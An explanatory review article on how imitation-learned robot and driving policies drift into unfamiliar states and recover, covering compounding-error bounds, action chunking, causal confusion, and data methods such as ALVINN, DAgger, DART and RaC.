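# How learned AI agents recover from distribution shift and off-route states

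## What it means for a learned agent to be off route

A learned agent is a machine or program whose behaviour comes from a function fitted to data rather than from hand-written rules. Common examples are robot arms, self-driving cars, walking robots and navigation models. Such agents tend to perform well in situations that resemble their training data and badly elsewhere. Often a small error of the agent's own puts it in an unfamiliar situation, where its next action is even less reliable. Imitation learning, reinforcement learning and control engineering all study how to build agents that get out of such situations and finish the task. These fields use many of the same terms in different ways, so this section defines them using one example.

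### A car that drifts towards the kerb

Suppose a company records many hours of careful human driving and trains a neural network only on these recordings. Each recording, called a demonstration, is a series of camera images, each paired with what the driver did with the wheel and pedals at that moment. The network learns to reproduce the driver's action from the image, a method known as behaviour cloning. The result is a policy, the function that turns what an agent observes into an action. Researchers write it π(a | o), the probability of action a given observation o.

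The state is everything about the car and its surroundings that affects what happens next, such as its position in the lane, its speed, the grip of its tyres, and a cyclist behind a parked van. The observation is only the part of the state that the sensors pick up. *A Survey of Zero-shot Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Kirk, Zhang and colleagues, 2021), a review of agents that learn by trial and reward, treats the step from state to observation as a separate function, which can change while the state stays the same.

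A rollout is one run of the policy, on a real road or in a simulator. Suppose that during a rollout the steering output is slightly off on a long bend and the car slides half a metre towards the kerb. The human drivers kept to the middle of the lane, so no recording shows the road from this position or the turn of the wheel that would bring the car back. The car is now in an off-route state, meaning one that no training trajectory passes through. Recovery means completing the journey from there without outside help.

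So far the car has only a reactive policy, which maps an image to an action without comparing what different actions would lead to. Engineers could add a world model, a learned model that predicts what will follow, usually given an action. It might predict that the tyre will hit the kerb in a second if the wheel is held still, but that the car will return to the lane if the wheel is turned five degrees. The car's computer is planning if it runs several candidate actions through the world model while driving and picks the one with the best predicted outcome. The score used to rank the outcomes often comes from a value function, a learned estimate of how well things will go from a given state.

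Robotics papers use "world model" loosely. The survey *World Model for Robot Learning* (2026) lists several uses of the term, including video predictors, models of compressed internal states and even implicit predictive structure inside large policies. It adopts a narrower definition that requires the predictions to be useful for control, planning, simulation, evaluation or data generation, which excludes a model that only produces believable street videos.

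### Four changes under one name

Distribution shift is a difference between the situations an agent was trained on and those it meets in use. Situations like those in the training data are in distribution, and all others are out of distribution. Sinha, Sharma and colleagues (2022), in *A System-Level View on Out-of-Distribution Data in Robotics*, point out that "out of distribution" has no generally accepted definition and that authors often leave its meaning implicit. Part of the confusion is that the term covers four quite different kinds of problem.

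Kirk and colleagues formally distinguish them. They describe an environment by its starting states, p(s₀); its observation function, φ; its transition function, T(s′ | s, a), which gives the next state after an action; and its reward function, R, which encodes the goal. A "context" that stays fixed for the whole trip can alter any of these. In their driving example, light and weather change the observations, a different city changes the starting states, the road surface changes the transitions, and the destination changes the reward.

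The first kind of shift changes only how the scene looks. If a car trained in daylight is driving at night, in the middle of its lane and at an ordinary speed, the right action is the same as at noon. Statisticians call this covariate shift, meaning that the inputs change while the correct answer for each input does not. No manoeuvre will bring back the daylight images, so the agent needs a second sensor or perception that can recover the familiar state from unfamiliar images. If it has neither, it should slow down.

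At the kerb, by contrast, light, road and destination are all as they were in training. This case fits the formalism of Kirk and colleagues less well than it first seems, because the change of state in their driving example is a new starting place. Drift needs no change in the environment at all. The probability of a particular rollout is

p(s₀) × π(a₀ | φ(s₀)) × T(s₁ | s₀, a₀) × π(a₁ | φ(s₁)) × T(s₂ | s₁, a₁) × …

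and the policy π appears at every step. Swap the human driver for an imperfect copy, leave everything else alone, and the car visits different states (compounding error is the name for how such deviations build up). Sinha and colleagues describe the same thing in a delivery drone. If a company uses a slow, cautious policy to collect data on how others behave around the drone, and then flies aggressively on models fitted to that data, the drone's own flying makes those models dangerously inaccurate. Recovery here requires an action that the demonstrations do not contain, and something has to supply it.

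Ice on the road changes how a car responds to actions. The same turn of the wheel now turns the car less, so even a perfect copy of the human action gives the wrong result, whether the car is in the middle of the lane or at the kerb. To recover, the agent has to find out how the car responds now by turning a little, measuring the effect and correcting. Planning alone doesn't solve this, because a world model fitted on dry roads still predicts dry-road outcomes. Sinha and colleagues note that slowly wearing actuators can likewise ruin the predictions of a drone's learned dynamics model. Most of the studies compared in *Trustworthy Reinforcement Learning Against Intrinsic Vulnerabilities* (2022) vary the transition function, which is this kind of change, so a claim that a method is "robust" may have little bearing on a car that has drifted.

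Finally, a passenger may ask the car to pull in at the kerb, so that a position that was previously an error becomes the destination. Camera images don't show this change, so the agent has to receive the new goal as an input. It also needs some knowledge of how the car moves that is separable from its habit of keeping to the lane. A policy trained only to copy lane-keeping has little such knowledge. A world model could be used to reach the new goal if someone supplies a new score for its predictions and its training data included driving close to a kerb.

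On a real road these changes occur together, and a remedy for one may not help with the next. For example, bad light leads to a poor steering output, which takes the car to the icy kerb.

A situation can also be unfamiliar to one component of an agent and familiar to another. In *Back on Track*, Crosby, Wang and colleagues (2026) took a published robot-arm policy with a success rate of 98.0% on a standard set of simulated table-top tasks. When they changed the arm's starting pose and the positions of the objects, success fell to 72.6%. They then trained a monitor, which watches a running policy and signals when it seems to be failing, on 200 rollouts per task under the same changes. The test situations were therefore unlike the standard benchmark set-up but very similar to the monitor's training data. The term "out of distribution" is of little use unless one specifies the component and the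 dataset. It also does not mean "about to fail". Sinha and colleagues note that a model can fail on rare inputs even when training and test data come from the same source.

### Noticing, getting back, resuming

To recover, an agent has to notice that it is in trouble, find actions that lead to a manageable state, and resume the task. A single network may do all this with no visible boundary between the steps, but Crosby and colleagues assigned them to separate parts, which makes them easier to see.

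Their monitor is a value function, trained on rollouts labelled only as success or failure, that estimates how close the policy is to completing the task. When the estimate shows too little progress, the monitor triggers an intervention. The threshold is lenient for roughly the first three seconds, because an arm that has not yet started has a similar value to one in difficulty. The monitor measures lost progress rather than how unusual the input is. A car may drive well in odd light, and it can get stuck behind a parked lorry when its view is ordinary.

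After the signal, a planner takes over. It starts from the policy's proposed action chunk (a short sequence of actions output at once), generates variations on it, predicts the result of each with a small world model and keeps the variations with the best values. The arm carries out the first part of the best sequence, and then the policy regains control. The planner aims for a state from which this particular policy is likely to finish the task, such as the middle of the lane for the car, rather than trying to finish the task itself. "Manageable" therefore always means manageable for a given policy.

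A world model is not the only way to find such a state:

- In *If at First You Don't Succeed, Backtrack* (2026), the robot arm retraces its recent motion and tries again. By the paper's own account this cannot help once the task has become physically impossible, and may not help where success needs a new strategy. Reversing the arm does not refill a cup that it has knocked over.
- In the experiments of *Back to the Manifold* (2022), the researchers moved a gripper in a random direction at the start of a task. Outside the training data the copying policy could behave randomly, while the added recovery policy steered the gripper back towards the demonstrated states, from which the task could go on.
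- *Out-of-Distribution Recovery with Object-Centric Keypoint Inverse Policy for Visuomotor Imitation Learning* (2024) deals with a bottle outside the part of the table that the demonstrations covered. A recovery policy derived from the original demonstrations guides the system back to a region where the base policy works well.

Resuming a route after a wrong turn is not trivial, because many navigation models use past images as well as the current one. *MOON* (2026), a paper on robots that follow spoken or written route instructions, discusses an earlier system that detects a wrong turn and drives the robot back to its last normal position, but leaves the model's image history as it was. The robot is then in the right corridor, but its input still includes images of the wrong one, a limitation that the system's developers acknowledge. The MOON method instead leaves the robot where it is,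 clears the history and passes control to an additional network trained for recovery.

An error can also change how much of the task is done. *RoboRecover* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) defines recovery as inferring how progress has changed, correcting what has gone wrong between the robot and the objects, and continuing towards the original goal. A robot that drops a cup on the way to the shelf has to go back and pick it up, because carrying on with an empty gripper wouldn't complete the task.

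This definition also separates recovery from tolerance. If a gust moves the car ten centimetres, the car is still within the range of positions that human drivers occupied in the recordings, and the ordinary policy can tolerate the perturbation. A gust that puts a wheel against the kerb requires recovery, because the correct response is absent from recordings of ordinary driving. Tests that change the scene before the start and count successes don't distinguish the two, since a policy may succeed without ever leaving familiar states. Li and colleagues therefore start their recovery tests in the middle of a task that has already gone wrong, and call a state recoverable only if the original instruction still makes sense and some other policy could complete the task from there.

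### VLAs and WAMs

Most recent robot experiments use one of two kinds of large policy. A vision-language-action model, or VLA, is a vision-language model, a network pretrained on images and text from the web, that has been trained further to output robot actions. *Vision-Language-Action Models* (Kadam and Parsa, 2026) traces the term to RT-2, a 2023 system that wrote robot actions as text. The typical input today is a set of camera images, an instruction such as "put the bowl on the cabinet" and the robot's joint positions. The output is an action chunk, A, so the policy has the form π(A | o). Two features matter for recovery. Most VLAs receive only the current time step, with no record of how the robot got where it is. The robot also cannot respond to a new error while it executes a chunk without querying the model again.

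A world-action model, or WAM, starts from a video-prediction model instead. It predicts future observations and actions together, p(O, A | o, ℓ), where O is the future images or a compressed form of them, A is the actions, o is the current observation, and ℓ is the instruction. In some WAMs, a video model first generates a short clip of the task going well, and a second network then infers the actions that would produce each change between frames. Others generate video and actions jointly.

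There is no settled definition of a world action model (WAM). NVIDIA's *Pretrained to Imagine, Fine-Tuned to Act* counts a policy as a WAM if it was built from a pretrained video or world model, even if it generates no video while the robot is running. *From World Models to World Action Models* (Zhang, Zeng and Zhang, 2026) requires action generation to be coupled with prediction during use, though its own list also includes policies that predict the future only as an extra training exercise. A policy's origin is easier to check than whether it couples action generation with prediction during use.

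Under either definition, a WAM does not have to plan. It can generate one future and act on it without comparing it to alternatives. The survey *World-Action Models for Robot Learning and Control* (2026) lists three uses for the predictions: selecting actions, training the policy and decoding actions from predicted changes. Only selecting among alternatives counts as planning. Kadam and Parsa cite Cosmos Policy as a WAM that can do this, because it predicts values as well as future states.

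WAMs are built on the hope that a model trained on a great deal of video has learned how scenes change when someone acts, which is hard to learn from web images and captions. NVIDIA's article calls VLAs and WAMs the two major bets in the field, and presents the supposed advantages as hypotheses that still lack clean, matched comparisons.

### Five views

Researchers have proposed five broad answers to the car's problem.

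1. Put recoveries in the training data, so that a plain policy can copy the way back from the kerb as it copies everything else.
2. Let the agent practise, so that it makes its own mistakes and learns from the results which actions get it out of them.
3. Plan with a learned model while acting, so that the agent can work out a way back that nobody demonstrated.
4. Put a slower reasoner above the fast controller, to reconsider the situation and issue a new instruction when the fast controller gets stuck.
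5. Build an agent that notices when it has left familiar ground and then returns, stops or asks a person for help.

These views are compatible, and *Back on Track* already joins a monitor to a planner. They differ on how much of recovery should be learned in training and how much should be worked out at run time. If training can teach the policy how to recover, a fast reactive network is enough, and any extra component adds delay and errors of its own. If training can never cover enough of the ways things go wrong, the agent has to work out some of its recovery at run time. In practice, the dispute is over whether a fast reactive policy joined to a slower planner or world model is more robust than the same policy alone.

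## Why small errors carry a copying policy into unfamiliar states

A cloned policy needs help, such as a planner, only if its own errors take it far enough off route. Since 2010, theorists have tried to work out how fast those errors add up as the task gets longer. Their answers range from no growth to exponential growth, mostly because they make different assumptions about the task and the learner.

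### The quadratic bound

*Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning* (Ross and Bagnell, 2010) gave the classic answer. Let T be the number of steps in a run (no longer the transition function), and let each step have a cost between 0 and 1, so the highest possible total cost is T. Let ε be the probability that the copy picks a different action from the expert, averaged over the states that the expert visits. Testing the copy on held-out demonstrations gives an estimate of ε. The derivation then has four parts.

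1. Start the expert and the copy in the same state under identical conditions. Until they first disagree, the copy passes through exactly the states that the expert would, so ε describes its error rate.
2. The chance of at least one disagreement during the run is no more than the sum of the chances at each step, which is Tε.
3. After a disagreement the copy may be in a state that no demonstration covers. Since ε says nothing about its behaviour there, assume the worst, which is an extra cost of T.
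4. The expected extra cost is therefore at most Tε × T = T²ε.

For a copying policy that errs once in a thousand steps (ε = 0.001) on a hundred-step task (T = 100), the bound allows an extra cost of 10 out of a possible 100. If each error added one unit of cost and didn't affect later steps, the extra cost would be Tε = 0.1. The hundredfold difference comes entirely from the third step of the argument, where one error can spoil the rest of the run.

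The extra cost reaches 10 only if all the errors fall at the start. *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) gives an informal argument that assumes the same error rate at every step. The first error comes at step t with probability ε(1 − ε)^(t−1) and ruins the remaining T − t + 1 steps. With the numbers above, the expected extra cost is about 4.9. For a task twice as long it is about 18.8, so it grows almost as the square of the task's length. In the shorter task, about 90% of runs contain no error, while the others lose about half their steps on average.

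### When a mistake is cheap to undo

The worst case in the third step is often too pessimistic, because a competent driver who takes the wheel can correct a drift of half a metre. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) quantifies this property, which later work calls recoverability. Its constant u is the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost of the run if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. For example, u is about 3 if the expert needs three bad steps to get back to the middle of the lane, and close to T if the wrong action sends the car off a cliff.

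The proof compares a series of runs in which the copy drives first and then hands over to the expert. Moving the handover one step later changes one action, which adds no cost if the copy agrees with the expert and at most u if it disagrees. Starting from a run driven entirely by the expert, T such changes give a run driven entirely by the copy, so the total extra cost is at most uTε. With u = 3 and the earlier numbers, this bound is 0.3 instead of 10.

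In this bound, however, ε is the error rate on the states that the copy itself visits, rather than the expert. A cloned policy may err once in a thousand steps in the middle of the lane and at nearly every step beside the kerb, where it has no examples. The constant u describes how easily the expert recovers, not whether the copy has learned to do the same. So the mild bound does not cover plain cloning, even on a forgiving task. To use it, a developer has to make the error rate low on the copy's own states, which the DAgger algorithm in the same paper does by asking the expert to label them.

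Labels from the expert may not help if mistakes are irreversible. *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* concludes that querying the expert cannot improve on behaviour cloning in the worst case.

### Must a longer task be harder to copy?

The quadratic bound takes ε as given and does not specify how many demonstrations are needed to reach it. *Provably Breaking the Quadratic Error Compounding Barrier in Imitation Learning, Optimally* (2021) points out that even in Ross and Bagnell's worst-case example, a single demonstration is enough to learn the task perfectly.

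*The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie, 2025) summarises a stronger result from Foster, Block and Misra (2024), that a learner that minimises the log loss may not be harmed by a longer horizon. The log loss is minus the logarithm of the probability that the copy gives to the expert's action. Its sum over a demonstration measures how probable the whole sequence of actions is under the copy, so training on it limits the chance δ that the copy departs from the expert anywhere in the run. If each run is scored only as a success or a failure, whatever its length, the copy's failure rate exceeds the expert's by at most δ.

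Task length then matters only if δ grows with it. A longer task gives the policy more chances to err, but each demonstration also contains more examples. If the same policy is used at every step, these two effects can cancel. For example, doubling T to 200 and halving ε to 0.0005 leaves Tε at 0.1.

This is consistent with the quadratic bound, which concerns a fixed ε and a cost that can rise to T. But it requires that the total cost stay capped, that the set of candidate policies not become richer as the task gets longer, and that this set contain the expert. The last condition often fails for robots. *Efficient Imitation Under Misspecification* (2025) notes that a robot may perceive and move differently from the person it copies, so some mistakes are unavoidable. The learner then has to interact with its environment to find out which mistakes compound.

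### Continuous actions

Another condition is that the copy must be able to match the expert exactly. This is reasonable for a choice among chess moves but not for a steering angle. If the driver turns the wheel by 5 degrees and the copy turns it by 5.01, that counts as an error. Simchowitz and colleagues show that a learner can come within about 1/n of a smooth function after n noiseless samples and still have an expected exact-match error of 1. The quadratic bound is useless when ε = 1, and the 2024 result depends on the same kind of matching. Rounding the angles doesn't solve the problem, because the rounding errors can also compound.

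With continuous actions, the question becomes whether small deviations shrink or grow. Simchowitz and colleagues choose conditions that look favourable. The expert is smooth and deterministic, and the system is stable, meaning that two runs that start from slightly different states and receive the same inputs converge exponentially. The system is also stable with the expert in control.

Any "simple" copying policy can fail badly on some specially constructed tasks. A simple policy responds smoothly to the current state, has no memory, and adds either no random noise or the same noise in every state. In the worst case, its performance falls short of the demonstrator's by an amount at least proportional to 1.05^T times the best achievable error on the demonstrations, where T is the number of steps, until the shortfall reaches a ceiling. The factor 1.05^T is about 130 for a hundred steps and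 17,000 for two hundred. The result applies to every method that learns only from the demonstrations, including offline reinforcement learning.

How can errors grow if everything is stable? The learner doesn't know how the system responds to its actions, and the demonstrations leave two possibilities open. Describe the state by two numbers, x₁ and x₂. Near the target the recordings have x₁ = 0, so they show how the expert responds to x₂ but never how it responds to x₁. Let *a* be the strength of the copy's response to x₁. For one choice of constants in the construction, once the copy has reproduced the expert's response to x₂, each step multiplies x₁ by

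- 1.2 + *a*, if the first system is the real one;
- −0.95 + *a*, if the second is.

The first system's expert uses *a* = −1.2 and the second's uses *a* = 0.95, and each removes a deviation in one step. Using the first expert's response in the second system multiplies the deviation by −2.15 each step, so its size more than doubles. Even the best compromise, *a* = −0.125, makes the deviation grow by 7.5% per step in either system. A policy that did nothing would be safe in both systems, because x₂ would limit x₁ in the first, but it would not be copying the expert.

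In simulations of this construction, error on held-out demonstrations fell as training continued, while the cost of rollouts rose, so held-out error was a poor guide for selecting policies. Random inputs did better than every learned policy. The task is contrived, so the result shows that such failures are possible, not that they are common in robot arms.

If the system is unstable without the expert's corrections, the worst case is 2^T, and no policy or training method can avoid it using such demonstrations alone. A learner that knew the dynamics could avoid it by restricting itself to policies that keep the system stable, though this might take a lot of computation. Plain cloning can also avoid it if the expert's states are scattered widely enough around the route, because its extra loss then grows at most in proportion to T.

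| Result | Copying error | Main assumptions | Extra cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ross and Bagnell | Chance of a wrong action on the expert's states | Cost of each step is at most 1 | At most T²ε |
| Ross and colleagues | Chance of a wrong action on the copy's own states | The expert can undo one wrong action at a cost of at most u | At most uTε |
| Foster, Block and Misra | Difference between the distributions of whole runs | Exact matching is feasible, total cost is capped, the policy set contains the expert and does not grow with T | Need not grow with T |
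| Simchowitz and colleagues, stable system | Size of the deviation on the expert's states | Unknown dynamics, simple copy | Worst case at least of order 1.05^T × error |
| Simchowitz and colleagues, unstable system | Same | Unknown dynamics, any copy | Worst case at least of order 2^T × error |
| Simchowitz and colleagues, scattered data | Same | Smooth copy, expert stabilises the system | At most of order T × error |

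### What action chunking changes

Most current robot policies output action chunks, so they are not simple in this sense. Halfway through a chunk, the robot's action depends on an observation from several steps earlier. This gives the policy a kind of memory, so the 1.05^T result does not apply to it.

Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues (2025), in *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning*, prove that sufficiently long chunks prevent exponential growth if the system is stable without feedback. In the example with x₁, a copy that reacts at every step applies its mistaken response each time, whereas a chunked copy applies it only when it starts a new chunk, and the system's own stability shrinks the deviation in between. Many robot arms meet this condition because the policy outputs a target position for the gripper and a conventional low-level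 controller steers the arm to it. For systems that don't, such as a machine that topples without constant correction, Zhang and colleagues instead add noise to the expert's actions during some demonstrations so that the recordings include the expert's corrections.

A more familiar explanation is that chunking helps because fewer decisions mean fewer chances to err. Lazzati, Stachowicz and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Why Does Action Chunking Improve Behavioral Cloning Performance in Robotic Control?* using delayed policies, which make a decision at every step but base it on an observation from k steps earlier. If chunking helped by reducing the number of decisions, delayed policies should do no better than ordinary ones.

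In theory, acting on an observation from k steps ago helps as much as predicting actions in chunks of k. The older observation comes from a time when the robot had drifted less, so it looks more like the training data. For smooth, deterministic systems, Lazzati and colleagues show that a memoryless copy's errors can grow as 2^T, while delayed and chunked policies both have an upper bound of order (k + 1)^(T/k), provided that the network also predicts the later actions accurately. Where each action sets the arm's next position almost directly, the memoryless copy's errors grow only quadratically, and a delay or chunk of k steps divides that growth by k. Ignoring constants, the extra cost of 10 in the running example would fall to 1 with k = 10.

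Delay alone reproduced the gain from chunking in one experiment but not in another. On 90 simulated table-top tasks from the Libero benchmark, policies that output one action at a time succeeded in 68.9% of runs, chunked policies in 89.2% and delayed policies in 94.0%. On Tool Hang, a harder task from the Robomimic benchmark, the success rates were 28.0%, 75.2% and 51.6%, so the delay accounted for only about half of the gain. Choosing the delay at random at each step raised success to 71.8%. Lazzati and colleagues infer that a chunked network acts like an ensemble, a group of models with partly independent errors, because it has learned to predict each action from observations of many different ages.

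Some of the benefit of action chunks and delays is unrelated to drift. People demonstrating how to open a drawer pause for several steps once the gripper reaches the handle. The scene hardly changes during the pause, so a policy that uses only the current image cannot determine when to start pulling. A chunk or a delay can reproduce the timing. But on several tasks, the one-step policy succeeded less often than the alternatives even though it predicted the demonstrator's actions about as well. Lazzati and colleagues attribute this difference to compounding error.

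Chunking therefore makes a robot less likely to leave the route through its own errors, but it doesn't supply the missing actions once the robot has left.

### Causal confusion

A policy may also have learned the wrong rule, whereas the explanation so far assumes that it learned the right one and applied it slightly inaccurately. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan et al., 2019) describes how a policy can base its actions on a cue that accompanies the right action in the recordings but does not cause it.

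The driver's previous action is a common cue of this kind. Suppose the car's network receives the last pedal position along with the camera image. A driver waiting at a red light keeps a foot on the brake for hundreds of steps and releases it once. A network that repeats the last action predicts all but one of those steps correctly, but the car never moves off. *Imitating, Fast and Slow* (2022) also attributes this copying by imitation agents to the high correlation between successive expert actions. Removing the pedal input may not solve the problem, because a network that sees several past images can often work out the last action from them. *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (2020) calls this the copycat problem.

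More demonstrations of the same kind need not help, since they contain the same correlation. The remedies try to break it or to hide the cue:

- De Haan and colleagues trained policies that relied on different subsets of the inputs and then, as the survey *Causal Machine Learning* (2022) explains, used targeted interventions to find the subset that really drives the expert. They validated this only in simplified, synthetic settings.
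- Pfrommer, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *Initial State Interventions for Deconfounded Imitation Learning*, vary the starting state to find inputs that the policy can safely ignore. They applied the method to two simple control tasks.
- *GABRIL* (2025) uses records of where people looked as an additional training signal, to draw the network's attention to what mattered.

Causal confusion and compounding error have the same symptoms. Pfrommer and colleagues describe causally confused agents as having low error on recorded data but performing poorly when they act, and the quadratic bound predicts the same for a good copy that drifts. Simchowitz and colleagues' construction shows that drift alone can cause this, since the learner sees the full state and no misleading cue. A successful remedy doesn't identify the cause either, because it may address both. For example, expert labels on the states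 the copy visits cover the places it drifts to and also break the link between its last action and the right one.

A direct test would vary the previous action and the car's position separately. The first trial would keep the car in the middle of the lane, where the demonstrations are dense, and feed the network a false previous action. If the network's output follows the false input, it relies on that cue. The second trial would give the network a correct history and move the car towards the kerb. Errors that appear only near the kerb would suggest that the demonstrations lack coverage there.

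The experiments of Lazzati and colleagues bear on this question but do not settle it. They report that policies conditioned on a full history of observations usually perform very poorly, much worse than policies that see one delayed observation. They believe this is because longer inputs need more data. But the copycat account predicts the same ranking, because a full history reveals the previous action and a single delayed observation mostly does not.

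## The case for putting recoveries in the training data

On this view, a policy fails in off-route states, such as beside the kerb, because its training data lacks examples of how to recover from them, so the remedy is to add those examples. Theory gives this view some support because the exponential lower bounds of Simchowitz and colleagues no longer apply to cloning if the expert's states are scattered widely enough around the route. This approach also requires no extra component while the policy runs.

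Competent drivers rarely go near the kerb, so a developer has to find a supply of off-route states and the right action for each one.

### ALVINN's shifted images

Around 1990, Dean Pomerleau of Carnegie Mellon University trained a small neural network called ALVINN to steer a converted van by imitating a human driver. Its input was a camera image reduced to 30 × 32 pixels, and it had five hidden units. In *Rapidly Adapting Artificial Neural Networks for Autonomous Navigation*, Pomerleau noted that ordinary driving gives the network no examples of how to correct a misalignment.

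Pomerleau simulated the misalignment with software that shifted and rotated each image to make 14 more, as if the van stood up to 1.25 metres to one side or pointed up to 6 degrees off course. He knew how the camera was mounted, so he could calculate these views using perspective geometry. He also used geometry to label each altered image with the steering direction that would take the van to the point the driver was heading for, a fixed distance ahead. After about five minutes of training on a person's driving at 4 miles per hour, the network could drive at up to 20 miles per hour.

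Adding shifted images to the training data corrects only the errors the designer anticipates. On a dirt road with a ditch on the right, ALVINN learned to steer by the ditch, and it swerved from side to side when it drove the other way. Shifting an image moves the road and the ditch together, so the extra images could not have corrected this error.

### DAgger

There is no simple formula for the right action when a gripper is tangled in a shirt. DAgger, short for dataset aggregation, asks an expert instead, and it takes the off-route states from the policy's own runs. In its basic form, the algorithm of Ross and colleagues works as follows:

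1. Record the expert and train a policy on the recordings.
2. Run the current policy and save the states that it visits.
3. Ask the expert which action they would take in each of those states.
4. Add these pairs to all the earlier data and train a new policy on the whole set.
5. Repeat from step 2, and finally keep the policy that does best in validation.

Suppose the car on the long bend needs its wheel turned 5 degrees left to stay in lane, and a good driver adds 1 degree for every 10 centimetres the car has drifted outwards. All the recordings come from the middle of the lane, so they never show this correction. The cloned policy has learned to turn the wheel 4.8 degrees however far the car has drifted.

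On a closed track, the policy drives and the car slides outwards by 10, 20, 30, 40 and then 50 centimetres. At each point an instructor records the steering angle she would choose, which is 6, 7, 8, 9 and 10 degrees, but the policy keeps control of the car. The developer adds these five pairs of position and angle to the original recordings and retrains the policy. In the combined data the angle depends on the car's position, so the new policy turns the wheel about 7 degrees when the car is 20 centimetres out, and the car comes back.

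One round is not enough because the new policy visits new states. It may overshoot towards the inside of the bend, where there are still no labels, so the next round collects labels there.

Repeating the process is meant to give the copy a low error rate on the states it reaches itself, which the mild bound uTε requires. In this bound, u is the cost of one mistake if the expert then takes over. Ross and colleagues prove that, after a number of rounds roughly proportional to uT, at least one of the trained policies has an extra cost of at most uTε_N plus a constant. The term ε_N is the lowest average error that any single policy of the chosen type can achieve on the states from all the rounds. The guarantee therefore helps only if one policy can fit both the demonstrations and the corrections.

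Ross and colleagues tested DAgger on a kart-racing game in which the kart can fall off a floating track. Training on more laps by the human expert did not reduce the number of falls, because the laps were all very similar. With DAgger, using one lap of data per round, the kart no longer fell off after 15 rounds. In a Super Mario game, the cloned policy often got stuck against obstacles. The expert always jumped from some distance away, so no example showed what to do when already touching one. DAgger's early policies also got stuck, but the expert labeled those states with the action to take, and later policies learned to get free.

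### Disturbing the demonstrations

*DART* (Laskey, Lee and colleagues, 2017) raises three objections to DAgger: labelling is tedious, a half-trained robot may enter dangerous states, and retraining after every round takes a lot of computation. DART instead leaves the expert in control but adds random noise to the expert's commands, so the robot strays slightly and the recording includes the expert's corrections.

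The noise should resemble the errors that the finished policy will make, but nobody knows these before training, so DART estimates them in stages. It trains a provisional policy on a first batch of demonstrations and measures how the policy's actions differ from the expert's. It uses these differences to shape the noise for the next batch, and scales that noise to a guess of the final policy's error. For example, if a provisional driving policy steers badly but brakes well, DART adds noise mainly to the expert's steering.

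On a simulated humanoid, DART's noise lowered the expert's score by only 5% during data collection, while the policies DAgger ran to collect data scored 80% below the expert. Laskey and colleagues report that DART matched DAgger on the simulated walking tasks. When four people taught a real robot to push clutter aside and grasp an object, DART performed 62% better on average than plain cloning. But the analysis assumes that the noise does not change how the expert behaves, which may be false for people. Small disturbances also keep the expert close to the usual route, so the recordings will contain few large failures.

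In *ChauffeurNet*, Bansal, Krizhevsky and Ogale (2018) returned to ALVINN's approach with far more data. They trained a driving network at Waymo on 30 million examples, about 60 days of continuous driving. With plain cloning, the car still got stuck behind parked vehicles on narrow streets, or hit them.

Bansal and colleagues took recorded paths, moved the midpoint by up to half a metre along each axis, turned the car's heading by up to 60 degrees, and fitted a smooth curve back to the original end point. This was practical because the network's input was a map-like drawing of the scene from above, which software can redraw from any position. Some of the altered paths ran into other vehicles or off the road. The researchers kept these paths but added training penalties for collisions and for leaving the road, since a network that only copied the paths would copy the collisions too. Their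 final model drove a real car, but the result supports using altered data with penalties rather than altered data alone.

### Human takeovers on robot arms

Operators find it awkward to give correct labels while a policy is moving the robot, so robotics groups usually let them take over. This variant is called HG-DAgger, for "human-gated". *DeMaVLA* (2026) applies it to cloth and other soft objects. The policy runs until the operator takes full control, and only the operator's actions enter the training set.

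Hu, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *RaC*, argue that operators tend to demonstrate the wrong thing at this point. When a hanger misses a shirt collar, a skilled operator pushes on from the awkward position and gets it in. This gives the policy a difficult manoeuvre to learn from an unfamiliar state. Hu and colleagues instead impose two rules:

- The operator first moves the arms back to a familiar position and then completes the current sub-task. A heat map over the camera image shows where the grippers spent their time in the original demonstrations.
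- The run ends after the intervention, so that later sub-tasks do not start from states that the policy would not have reached by itself.

The first rule relies on backing off needing less precision than finishing. A policy can start hanging a shirt from many positions, but very few positions put the hanger correctly inside it. Backing off also lets the policy try again. If each attempt has a 60% chance of success and attempts are independent, the chance of succeeding within three attempts is 1 − 0.4³, or about 94%. The gain is much smaller if the policy misjudges the collar in the same way each time, and the policy can't try again if it tears the shirt.

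The RaC policy succeeded in 78.3% of 60 trials on a shirt-hanging task after training on five hours of human data. ALOHA Unleashed, an earlier system, reached 75.0% on a similar task with 5,345 demonstrations, or about 89 hours. The robots and policies differed, so this is not a controlled comparison. Hu and colleagues also collected ordinary full demonstrations of the task on their own robot and found that RaC was at least twice as data-efficient as training on those, a much smaller advantage than the comparison with ALOHA Unleashed suggests.

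The comparison with HG-DAgger is more informative because it tests which kind of correction is useful. RaC did better with the same amount of data in every round. In a simulated assembly task, operators recorded three to ten frames of pushing on for every frame of backing off when they did not have to back off first, and one to two when they did. Successful runs also lasted longer under RaC, which suggests that the policy was retrying rather than just making fewer mistakes.

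Ordinary demonstrations contain few recoveries. Hu and colleagues examined a 1% sample of DROID, a large public collection of robot demonstrations, and found at least one recovery in only 3.68% of episodes. They also doubt that having people stage failures would supply the missing recoveries, because the staged states may differ from those a learned policy gets into.

### Generating the way back

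*XPACE* (2026), from XPENG Robotics, does not need the operator. XPACE is a video model for a humanoid robot that can act either as a WAM or as a simulator that generates video of what would happen if the robot made a specified movement.

To make a recovery, the XPACE team picks a moment in a real demonstration, called the pivot, and moves one hand away from its position p and back again. At step j of the inserted segment, the hand is at

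p + μ × d(j) × v

where v is a direction, μ is the distance moved per frame, and d(j) counts up from 1 to k and then back down to 0. Since k is 8 or 16, the segment lasts 16 or 32 frames. The simulator generates the images. The real video runs up to the pivot and resumes after the hand has returned to it. The training clip starts when the hand is farthest away, so the policy sees the way back and the rest of the task but never copies the deviation.

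The segment is short because the simulator also suffers from compounding error. It generates video in blocks of 16 frames, each based partly on earlier blocks, so mistakes in the images build up. A 32-frame segment needs only two blocks. In a longer segment, the prescribed movements would still be exact, but they would be paired with increasingly false images. If the simulator also generated the following minute of pouring water, the bottle might gradually change shape or slide through the fingers, and the policy would learn to act on scenes that cannot occur. Real video avoids this problem in the part of the task where contact with objects matters most.

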